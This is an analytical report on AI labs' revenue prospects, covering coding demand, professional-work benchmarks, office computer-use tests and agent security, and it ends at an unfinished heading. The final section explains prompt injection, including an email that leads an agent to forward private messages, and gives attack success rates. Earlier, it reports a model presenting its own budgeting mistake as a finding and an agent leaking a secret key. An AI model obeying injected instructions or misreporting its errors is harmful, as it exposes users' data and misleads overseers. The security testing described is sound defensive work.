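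Customers' spending has so far grown much faster than that. At the end of September, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to GeekPark, meaning that the same business customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. At more than 200 companies that the analytics firm Weave tracks, the cost per Claude Code user more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but the number of active users still tripled. Many engineers told The Information that they didn't want to switch, according to 虎嗅网.

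But these customers were paying more per person for agents that could suddenly do more, so their spending is little evidence of what happens when the same ability gets cheaper. The July plateau is a reason for caution. 虎嗅网 attributes it to a limited supply of programmers, with the easiest ones to win over already using Claude Code. It could also have been a pause before a better model, since Anthropic's total sales grew quickly again in October.

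An elasticity of 2 is hard to sustain with today's agents because people must review the code they write. A company can order three times as many small programs only if someone checks three times as much code, and its engineers are already busy. Better automatic tests would help, as would agents that review each other's work, though a second agent may miss the same errors as the first. Companies would have far more reason to buy extra software if an agent could take a project from brief to accepted code with only an hour or two of an engineer's time.

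Price cuts will probably keep coding revenue growing for a while, but more slowly than in early 2026. For Anthropic, that growth could provide much of the coding half of its 2028 revenue target. A further doubling by 2030, which OpenAI in particular would need, depends on agents that can finish multi-day projects and write code that other people can keep working on.

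## How well does AI do the paid work of other professions?

On short office documents with complete instructions, the best AI models probably match experienced professionals more often than not. They do much worse on whole freelance projects, where the best published score is 15.8%. When Epoch AI gave six models its own staff's work this autumn, none did any task as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

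These results come from work-based tests, which use tasks people do for pay and judge the output by professional standards. The milestone for complete office deliverables requires AI to match the paid human on half of all projects. Whether it has already done so depends heavily on the test.

### How GDPval works

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 American occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, including government, retail and wholesale trade. Within each sector, it picked about five occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work. It had GPT-4o label every task that a US Labor Department database lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.

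OpenAI then recruited professionals in those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. In one, an audio technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. Half of the published tasks take a professional five hours or less.

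To grade a model, OpenAI shows another professional in the same occupation the request and two unlabeled deliverables, the model's and the human's. The grader ranks the deliverables, which takes more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected nine such comparisons per task for each model. The graders could sometimes guess which was which, because Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work and OpenAI's models used many em dashes.

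The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work as good as or better than the human's. GDPval covers only selected tasks, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that AI could do half of an occupation's work. The rate also depends on how good the human's work was, so a model can win with work that still needs corrections or lose with work a client would happily use. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

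### From 47.6% in 2025 to now

In the first results, published in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for how its slides and documents looked, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model had low win-or-tie rates in some other sectors. Rates were highest on tasks that take a person under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

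Scores for OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5% with GPT-4o to 39% with GPT-5, which came out 15 months later. If the best score has kept rising at that pace since Opus 4.1, it is now about 74%. This extrapolation may be too low, because in mid-2026 One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots* listed GDPval among the measures on which progress was still speeding up.

Work that loses to a human's on GDPval is often still usable. OpenAI asked a second group of professionals to review the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about half as acceptable but weaker than the human's, 23% as better, and 29% as bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic ones, about 3%, were harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit to use, including nearly 2% that were dangerous.

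A customer could have used about four in five of GPT-5's deliverables in some form, twice its win rate. But about one in 55 was dangerous, so someone would have had to read them all.

GDPval also makes the work easier than it is in an office, because the request contains everything the model needs to know. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or talking to colleagues. The model gets one attempt and can't show a draft to check whether it is on the right track.

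### GDPval-AA ranks models against each other

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs GDPval-AA, its own version of the test using OpenAI's tasks. The models it tests can run commands and browse the web. In the first version, two models answered the same request and a third, Gemini 3 Pro, chose the better answer, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. OpenAI's main test instead uses human judges and compares each model with a person.

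The firm turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A model rated d points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, so it should beat the DeepSeek model 82% of the time and Claude Opus 5, which came out in July and scores 1730, about 69% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are too close to the leader to separate, because each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points. Anthropic's most powerful public model, Fable 5.2, scores 1830, no better than the smaller Sonnet 5.5. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen.

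A rating of 1866 doesn't show whether a professional would accept the work, and the ratings wouldn't change if every model improved by the same amount. But the ranking suggests that competition will push prices down, because a company that mainly needs documents and spreadsheets can choose among American and Chinese models that do about equally well.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on real freelance commissions. The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI companies. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. They come from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

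Scale AI reports that the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much bigger projects raise the average to 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. At that average, the freelancers earned about $21 an hour.

For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone, and ordered a 3D model and photorealistic images in two colors of gold. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

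### From 2.5% to 15.8%

| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026. It first reported a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元, US export controls had interrupted that evaluation after 218 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the rest. The revised figure of 15.8% equals 38 of 240 projects, so the Center probably graded the remaining projects later.

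Better models account for only part of the increase, because the Center also improved the conditions agents work under. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when they need one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acts as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

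According to the Center, current models can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Much of their other work looks right at first but has flaws that show when someone opens the file. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without textures. The Center wouldn't accept any of Fable 5's three showcased deliverables as finished work.

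An agent that succeeds on 15.8% of projects is hard to sell when nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. If an average attempt cost $50, each accepted project would cost $316, more than the median project's price. The customer would also have to review about five failures for every success. Customers who used the agent only for the kinds of work it does well would see a much higher success rate, so the average understates what a lab could earn from coding or digital art.

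The success rate is rising quickly, though. The odds of success rose 7.3-fold in about eight months, from 0.026 to 0.188. At the same pace, they would rise another 5.3-fold and reach even odds, a 50% success rate, around February 2027. If half of the improvement (measured in doublings of the odds) came from the better conditions, which a lab can't repeat every year, the date moves to about September 2027. Both dates are extrapolated from two data points, and the last gains may be the hardest. Even so, Anthropic could plausibly reach 50% on this test well before the middle of 2028.

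The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, which is a reason to trust rankings like GDPval-AA's more than the quality levels that AI judges report.

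### Why the two tests disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 fields |
| Scored tasks | 220 | 240 |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Average human time | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio, web apps |
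| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Project length alone can't explain a gap this large between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer, and longer tasks did lower scores on GDPval. But within the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything it rises slightly.

The kind of output probably matters most. A model can write a memo or a spreadsheet directly as text and formulas, but to produce a building plan or an animation, it has to use specialist programs and check whether the result looks right. The freelance projects involve 72 file types and often require several deliverables. A client who ordered a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures may reject the whole job because the pictures are poor. GDPval also includes some audio, video and design tasks, but documents make up more of it. In the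 2025 test, Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text.

Missing context and one-shot grading don't explain why one score was 19 times the other, because both tests supply a clear brief and neither lets the agent ask the client a question. These simplifications make both scores higher than the same models would get working for a busy manager who made a vague request.

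At typical wages, GDPval's tasks are worth roughly $40 to $55 an hour, at least twice what the freelancers earned. AI does better on this higher-paid work, so its low freelance scores are less of an obstacle to the revenue targets than they might seem.

### What happened when Epoch AI tried to automate its own work

Epoch AI gave models real tasks from its office, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. The idea began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried in early 2026 to hand his job to AI agents. The agents failed all three tasks he picked. By October, the test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

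The score is the share of checklist items that the model's work meets. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center.

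A model can score an average of 82% and still pass no tasks, because a task counts as automated only if the model meets every item. If a task had ten items and the model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten 14% of the time. At 65% per item, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. The items a model misses are also often the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it is 65% of the way to doing the job.

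Several failures came from poor judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still crammed too much into one graph for readers to follow. In November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits how far a customer can rely on one model to check another.

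Epoch's results may also help explain the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but customers may have noticed a difference that did not show up in the benchmarks. But Epoch is only one small employer, and its research tasks may suit Claude.

AI has already taken over a small part of the work. Epoch removed a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Much of the revenue from office work will probably arrive this way, as AI gets good enough at one narrow task after another that people stop redoing its work.

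### Law, finance, consulting and data analysis

OpenAI's model does better on a test focused on expensive professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including finance, law, trading and chip design, but finds it poor at software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 specialist data companies.

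Kan and colleagues also criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2, so a test should focus on the fields where the strongest models will matter most. The objection is relevant to revenue because an administrator's routine letter may never need a frontier model, while a trading firm might pay a great deal for a small advantage. But a narrow set of fields would mean fewer customers, and labs need many to meet their targets for 2028 and 2030.

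Some newer tests grade professional work more as a client would. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has a legal test with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, three judges grade each deliverable point by point and check it against the source documents. A deliverable with one serious invented fact gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The rule suits law, where a single made-up case can cost a firm far more than the memo was worth. In APEX-Agents, agents carry out long professional-services assignments that involve several programs, and in AA-Briefcase they produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos for realistic business projects. Artificial Analysis reports AA-Briefcase results as Elo ratings, which also rank models without showing how often a client would accept the work.

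*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) tested models on 40 complete projects, each graded automatically against its own rubric. Most recent models did well on the structured parts, but results varied considerably between models. The automatic grader may have been too generous, as the Center for AI Safety's was.

ORGWorld tests whether agents can get through a simulated nine-hour workday while their duties change and they have to follow the organization's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Fable's score is high for such long work, but a simulated office is more orderly than a real one. The wide spread in scores suggests that a lab with a better model could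 still charge more for this kind of work.

### Which deliverables could labs sell today?

| Work | Best evidence | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple charts | Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one at Epoch in one try | Glance at the result |
| Short documents and spreadsheets with full instructions | 47.6% win or tie on GDPval in 2025, perhaps about 74% now | Have someone in the profession review them |
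| Analysis of a well-defined question | Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one Epoch task | Frame the question and check the reasoning |
| Research reports and experiments | No model met Epoch's employee standard | Decide what matters and redo weak parts |
| Drawings, 3D models and video | Fable 5's three showcased projects were not good enough to deliver | Finish the job or hire a professional |

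AI has probably passed the milestone for the short, fully specified documents in the second row, but it hasn't for whole projects. In the last two rows, progress on drawings and video depends partly on how well agents can operate professional software through the screen, while research needs better judgment about which results are important and whether they are real. Judgment may take longer to improve because it is hard to score automatically, which makes it harder to train. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found that the model often performs at the level of a human expert but is well behind in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for a reviewer to catch.

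AI models can produce short documents for much less than they are worth to customers. A GDPval task takes $361 of a professional's time on average, and reviewing the model's version costs $86. At a 47.6% success rate, a customer saves an average of $172 in wages per task, which leaves up to $86 to pay for the model's work after the cost of review. At a 74% success rate, that maximum rises to $181. Mistakes that reviewers miss would lower both amounts. GPT-5 did each task for less than a dollar of computing at OpenAI's list prices.

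The labs' share of that difference will depend on competition. At $10 per document, they would have to sell 4.5 billion documents a year to earn $45 billion, or about two a week for each of 45 million office workers. That is $1,000 a year per worker, only slightly more than Anthropic now earns from each person who uses Claude Enterprise for work other than coding. To earn much more per person, a lab would have to sell larger pieces of work, such as whole client projects, and agents still fail most of those.

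## Can agents operate ordinary office software well enough to sell outside coding?

Agents now finish short jobs in ordinary office software more often than the people in the best-known test did, but they complete fewer than half of the jobs that take a person an hour or two. By a rough estimate, businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $40 billion a year for work other than coding. The two companies' targets probably require four to seven times that.

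### Why coding came first

Programmers already kept their work in text files, which an agent can read and change directly. Automated tests show within minutes whether a change broke something, and version control lets an agent undo its mistakes. Programmers had also spent decades building command-line tools, mostly to automate their own chores.

An accounts department has much less of this. Many office programs have no application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program control another. Employees sign in with passwords and codes sent to their phones. The records for a single job may be spread over an inbox, a spreadsheet and a supplier's website, and some rules aren't written down. Everyone in the office may know that one customer gets an extra week to pay, but a new agent would send that customer a reminder on the due date.

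*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of long office tasks, includes an expense claim that shows how these problems combine. The agent has to follow a PDF guide to fill in an old reimbursement website, find the employee's details in an earlier report, pick the right amounts out of messy receipts, and match them to emails and bank records. Partway through, a new email changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

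### How an agent uses a screen

Computer use means operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. The model receives the user's request and a screenshot, then outputs an action, such as a click at a particular point, a typed phrase or Ctrl+C. A separate program carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a step limit.

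Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *cua-speedrun* that two or three seconds typically pass between an action and the next screenshot, on top of the model's thinking time. Agents can save time by choosing several actions at once. GPT-6 Astra averaged 127 seconds per task this way and 183 seconds when limited to one action at a time, with the same score.

When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the screenshot delay to milliseconds, Astra's average time rose from about 90 seconds to 99, because the screenshots often arrived before a menu or window had opened and Astra had to take another. Less thinking can also make an agent slower. On its low thinking setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview kept repeating actions that didn't work. It took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6%, compared with 268 seconds and 57.6% on the medium setting.

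### Clicking or a direct connection?

An agent can mark an invoice as paid through an API with one command and get back a confirmation or an error message. Through the screen, it has to find the invoice, open it, click the right box and check that the change was saved. If that takes a minute, 500 invoices take more than eight hours. With an API, the agent could write a short program that processes all 500 in seconds.

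Long computer-use tasks can also be expensive. In the June 2026 results for OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 and generated 224,000 tokens per task. Even at $40 per million tokens, a higher price than most models have, that output would have cost only about $9. Most of the bill was probably for input, since an agent has to process new screenshots along with the record of its earlier actions.

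Direct connections have their own weaknesses. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work on OSWorld 2.0 through code, APIs and files. It did well when the software gave it structured access, but worse when a requirement appeared only on the visible pages. Opus 4.7 split its work about evenly between direct connections and the screen. MiniMax M3, which kept switching between the two, scored zero on 45% of tasks.

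Someone also has to build and maintain each connection. According to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), OpenAI is selling Astra partly as a way to avoid this work. Customers will probably build connections for high-volume work, such as invoices, and have agents use the screen for the many small programs that nobody would pay to connect.

### Short jobs: from 12% to 86%

The research group XLANG Lab released OSWorld in April 2024. The test gives agents 369 tasks on a real desktop, 101 of them involving more than one program, and uses a script to check the final state of the computer. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. A typical task took a person about two minutes. In July 2025, XLANG Lab fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified (XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*).

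Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialist system at 90.2% as of August 2026. Aggarwal and colleagues later measured 91.6% for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a sample of 50 tasks, with partial credit. Astra cost $0.71 per task and Gemini $0.11, compared with $1.50 for two minutes of an office worker's time at $45 an hour.

The human score on OSWorld comes from computer science students who hadn't used the software before. An employee who uses a program every day would probably do better, so an agent that passes the human score may still do worse than an experienced worker. Good scores on OSWorld also don't always carry over to other programs. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested agents on a wider range of desktop software, where one small model's success rate was 5.7%, compared with a reported 52.3% on OSWorld. GPT-5.4 did best in the *OpenComputer*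 tests, at 68.3%.

### Jobs that take an hour or two

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab built 31 working websites for it, including banking, email and team chat, and scores each job on 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, an agent completes a job only if it passes every checkpoint, and its partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes.

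| Agent | Jobs completed | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Steel.dev |

The later results come from the leaderboards in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* and on Steel.dev, which combine runs with different settings, so small differences mean little. The completion rate matters more to a customer than the partial score, because an expense claim with 21 of 27 details right will probably be sent back.

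In the June results, agents usually failed because they forgot requirements, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work. They rarely failed because they couldn't click the right button. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that take a person under 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. Some agents also did damage. One published a project to a shared code site with a secret access key still in its files.

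Agents are now much cheaper on these jobs. Aggarwal and colleagues measured GPT-6 Astra at $7.39 and about 15 minutes per job, with a partial score of 75.0% on a sample of 52. OpenAI reports about 40 minutes from its own simulations. A person takes 1.6 hours, which costs $72 at $45 an hour. An agent that completed 44% of such jobs at $7.39 each would save money if checking took less than about 32 minutes per job, ignoring the cost of missed mistakes. In June, an agent cost $72 per job, so it couldn't have saved money even if it had never failed.

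The milestone for ordinary software requires 95% success on hour-long jobs. On OSWorld, the odds of success rose from 0.14 in April 2024 to 6.1 in August 2026, doubling about every five months. If the odds on OSWorld 2.0 double at the same rate from Opus 5's 44% success rate, agents would reach 95% around the middle of 2028, halfway through Anthropic's target year. The first gain on OSWorld 2.0 was much faster than that, but Fable 5.1, released after Opus 5, didn't improve on its completion rate.

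### Browser and business tests, and their mistakes

WebArena, a 2023 test, uses working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. People completed 78% of its tasks, and the best GPT-4 agent completed 14%. AutomationBench simulates office tasks that span several applications. Claude Fable's score on it rose from 17.1% in version 5 to 31.4% in version 5.1, according to Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users*. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9% on what appears to be the same test. If Fable keeps improving at its pace since June, it would reach 95% around August 2027, almost a year earlier than the OSWorld estimate. Both dates assume that the last few percent are no harder than the rest.

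The tests also contain errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the checker rejected a good answer or because the task was impossible. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into broken search engines and pages that block bots.

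| Test | Failures reviewed | Wrongly marked as failures |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | None |

WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a program that companies use for internal requests. WorkArena's checker did well, probably because it only has to look at particular records and fields.

If 17.5% of Fable 5's failures on OSWorld were graded incorrectly, its true score would be about 88.5% instead of 86.0%. The correction may be larger for the best agents, since broken tasks make up more of their remaining failures. But Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they couldn't tell how often a test passes work that a customer would reject.

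### What the labs sell to office workers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its general office agent, on July 9, 2026 (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows*), after Anthropic had released its equivalent, Claude Cowork. Both can browse the web, manage files, operate other programs and produce finished documents or spreadsheets. An employee might give one a folder of receipts and ask for a completed expense claim. OSWorld results suggest that the agent could usually do a two-minute task alone, but someone would have to check a claim as complicated as the one in OSWorld 2.0.

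Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 10 million users less than two weeks after ChatGPT Work launched, nearly double the figure at the start of July, according to InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026). By late August, 20 million people were using OpenAI's agents each week, but OpenAI hasn't published how many of them were using ChatGPT Work. Neither company appears to have published separate revenue for its office agent.

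OpenAI's sales growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to almost 50% in the third (21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026)). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, names ChatGPT Work, coding agents and the GPT-5.6 Sol model among the causes, but their effects are hard to separate.

ChatGPT Work comes with OpenAI's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, which cap each person's usage. Companies that build their own agents pay by the token. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Astra, and a quarter of that for Sol. Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2 as OpenAI does for Astra, and half as much for Opus 5.5. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work, at less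 than a third of the cost. Subscribers get more work for the same fee, which may win new customers but doesn't raise revenue from existing ones unless they move to a bigger plan.

### How much non-coding revenue do the targets need?

Neither company publishes the split between coding and other revenue, so these estimates use the earlier assumptions that coding brings in half of Anthropic's revenue and Codex brings in 45% of OpenAI's business revenue. Blake reports that more than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses. For the target years, the table uses the business revenue from the generous and strict cases and assumes that each company earns $100 billion from coding, which is optimistic.

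| | Anthropic now | Anthropic 2028 | OpenAI now | OpenAI 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | $65 billion | $170–175 billion | $26 billion | $200–310 billion |
| From coding | $40 billion | $100 billion | $12 billion | $100 billion |
| From other work | $25 billion | $70–75 billion | $14 billion | $100–210 billion |
| Share from other work | 38% | 41–43% | 54% | 50–68% |

Non-coding revenue has to roughly triple at Anthropic in under two years and grow 7 to 15 times at OpenAI by 2030. Its share of total revenue hardly has to change at either company, except in OpenAI's strict case. If coding revenue falls short of $100 billion, non-coding revenue has to make up the difference.

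Today's estimates could easily be wrong by several billion dollars. Some of Anthropic's coding revenue comes from individuals, so its business customers may spend more than $25 billion on other work. OpenAI's figure is probably too high because it includes sales to companies that make coding tools.

Anthropic would need about 80 million office users, at the price they pay now, to earn $70 billion to $75 billion from them. With fewer users, each would have to pay more, and they would probably do so only if agents could take over tasks that take an hour or more, which agents still fail more often than not.

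### Customer service

Agents have already replaced more routine work in customer service than in any other office job. The requests are short, many arrive as text, and an agent can pass the difficult ones to a person. Sellers usually report a resolution rate, the share of conversations the agent closes without human help. Intercom reported in 2025 that its Fin agent resolved about two-thirds of conversations, up from about a quarter when it launched in 2023. The rate can include customers who gave up, so it probably overstates how many got what they wanted.

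Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and done the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost and quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. But it kept the assistant, and later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologized. The staff union said that calls had been rising.

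Both reversals involved older models, and today's agents would probably do better. But customer service is too small to supply much of the missing revenue. At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolved request, $70 billion a year would take about 70 billion resolved requests a year, more than eight for every person alive. The lab supplying the model would also receive only part of that price.

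## Are agents secure enough to be given access and authority?

Agents are secure enough to work under supervision or within narrow limits, but not to act alone on messages from strangers. In tests published in September 2026, an attacker with 200 tries per scenario hijacked agents running on Claude Fable 5.1 in 36 of 40 coding scenarios and 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios, even with Anthropic's safeguards on. The milestone for acting safely on untrusted material is that attackers succeed in under 1% of test cases after 100 tries.

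### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever the agent has opened, such as an email or a web page, as a single stream of tokens. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in its design forces it to treat an email as information rather than instructions. A prompt injection exploits this. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's safety tests) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox. One email contains a hidden request for private messages, and the agent forwards them as if the user had asked.

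Websites had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a database ran text from a web form as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models can't be fixed this way because they only predict the next token. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

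The possible harm depends on what the agent can see and do. An agent that reads only public web pages and writes a summary can be tricked into writing a bad summary. If it can also read private data, it might leak some of that data. If it can send messages, change records or spend money, an attacker can use those powers too. The most useful office agents have access to private data, read untrusted content and can act. The expense-claim job in OSWorld 2.0, for example, involves bank records, other people's emails and a form to submit.

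### One attempt and a hundred

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. At a 0.1% success rate, an attacker has the same chance after sending the message to 1,000 inboxes.

Gray Swan, a security firm, has measured how attackers' success rate grows with repeated attempts. The September test draws on 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions, across 37 scenarios. The 2025 test used different attacks, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

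| Model | Tested | One attempt | Ten attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 |

The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts. A 4.7% success rate per attempt would imply 99% if attempts were independent. Some scenarios probably resisted every attack while others failed quickly, so a buyer could benefit from finding out which jobs are most vulnerable.

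Claude models did much better than their rivals. In the September test, attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts. For most of the other rivals, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures, but Gray Swan ran the test and developed it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

Scores on a fixed set of attacks increasingly overstate security as the attacks age. Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% by September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The newer attacks are the most likely reason for the increase.

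### Attackers who adapt

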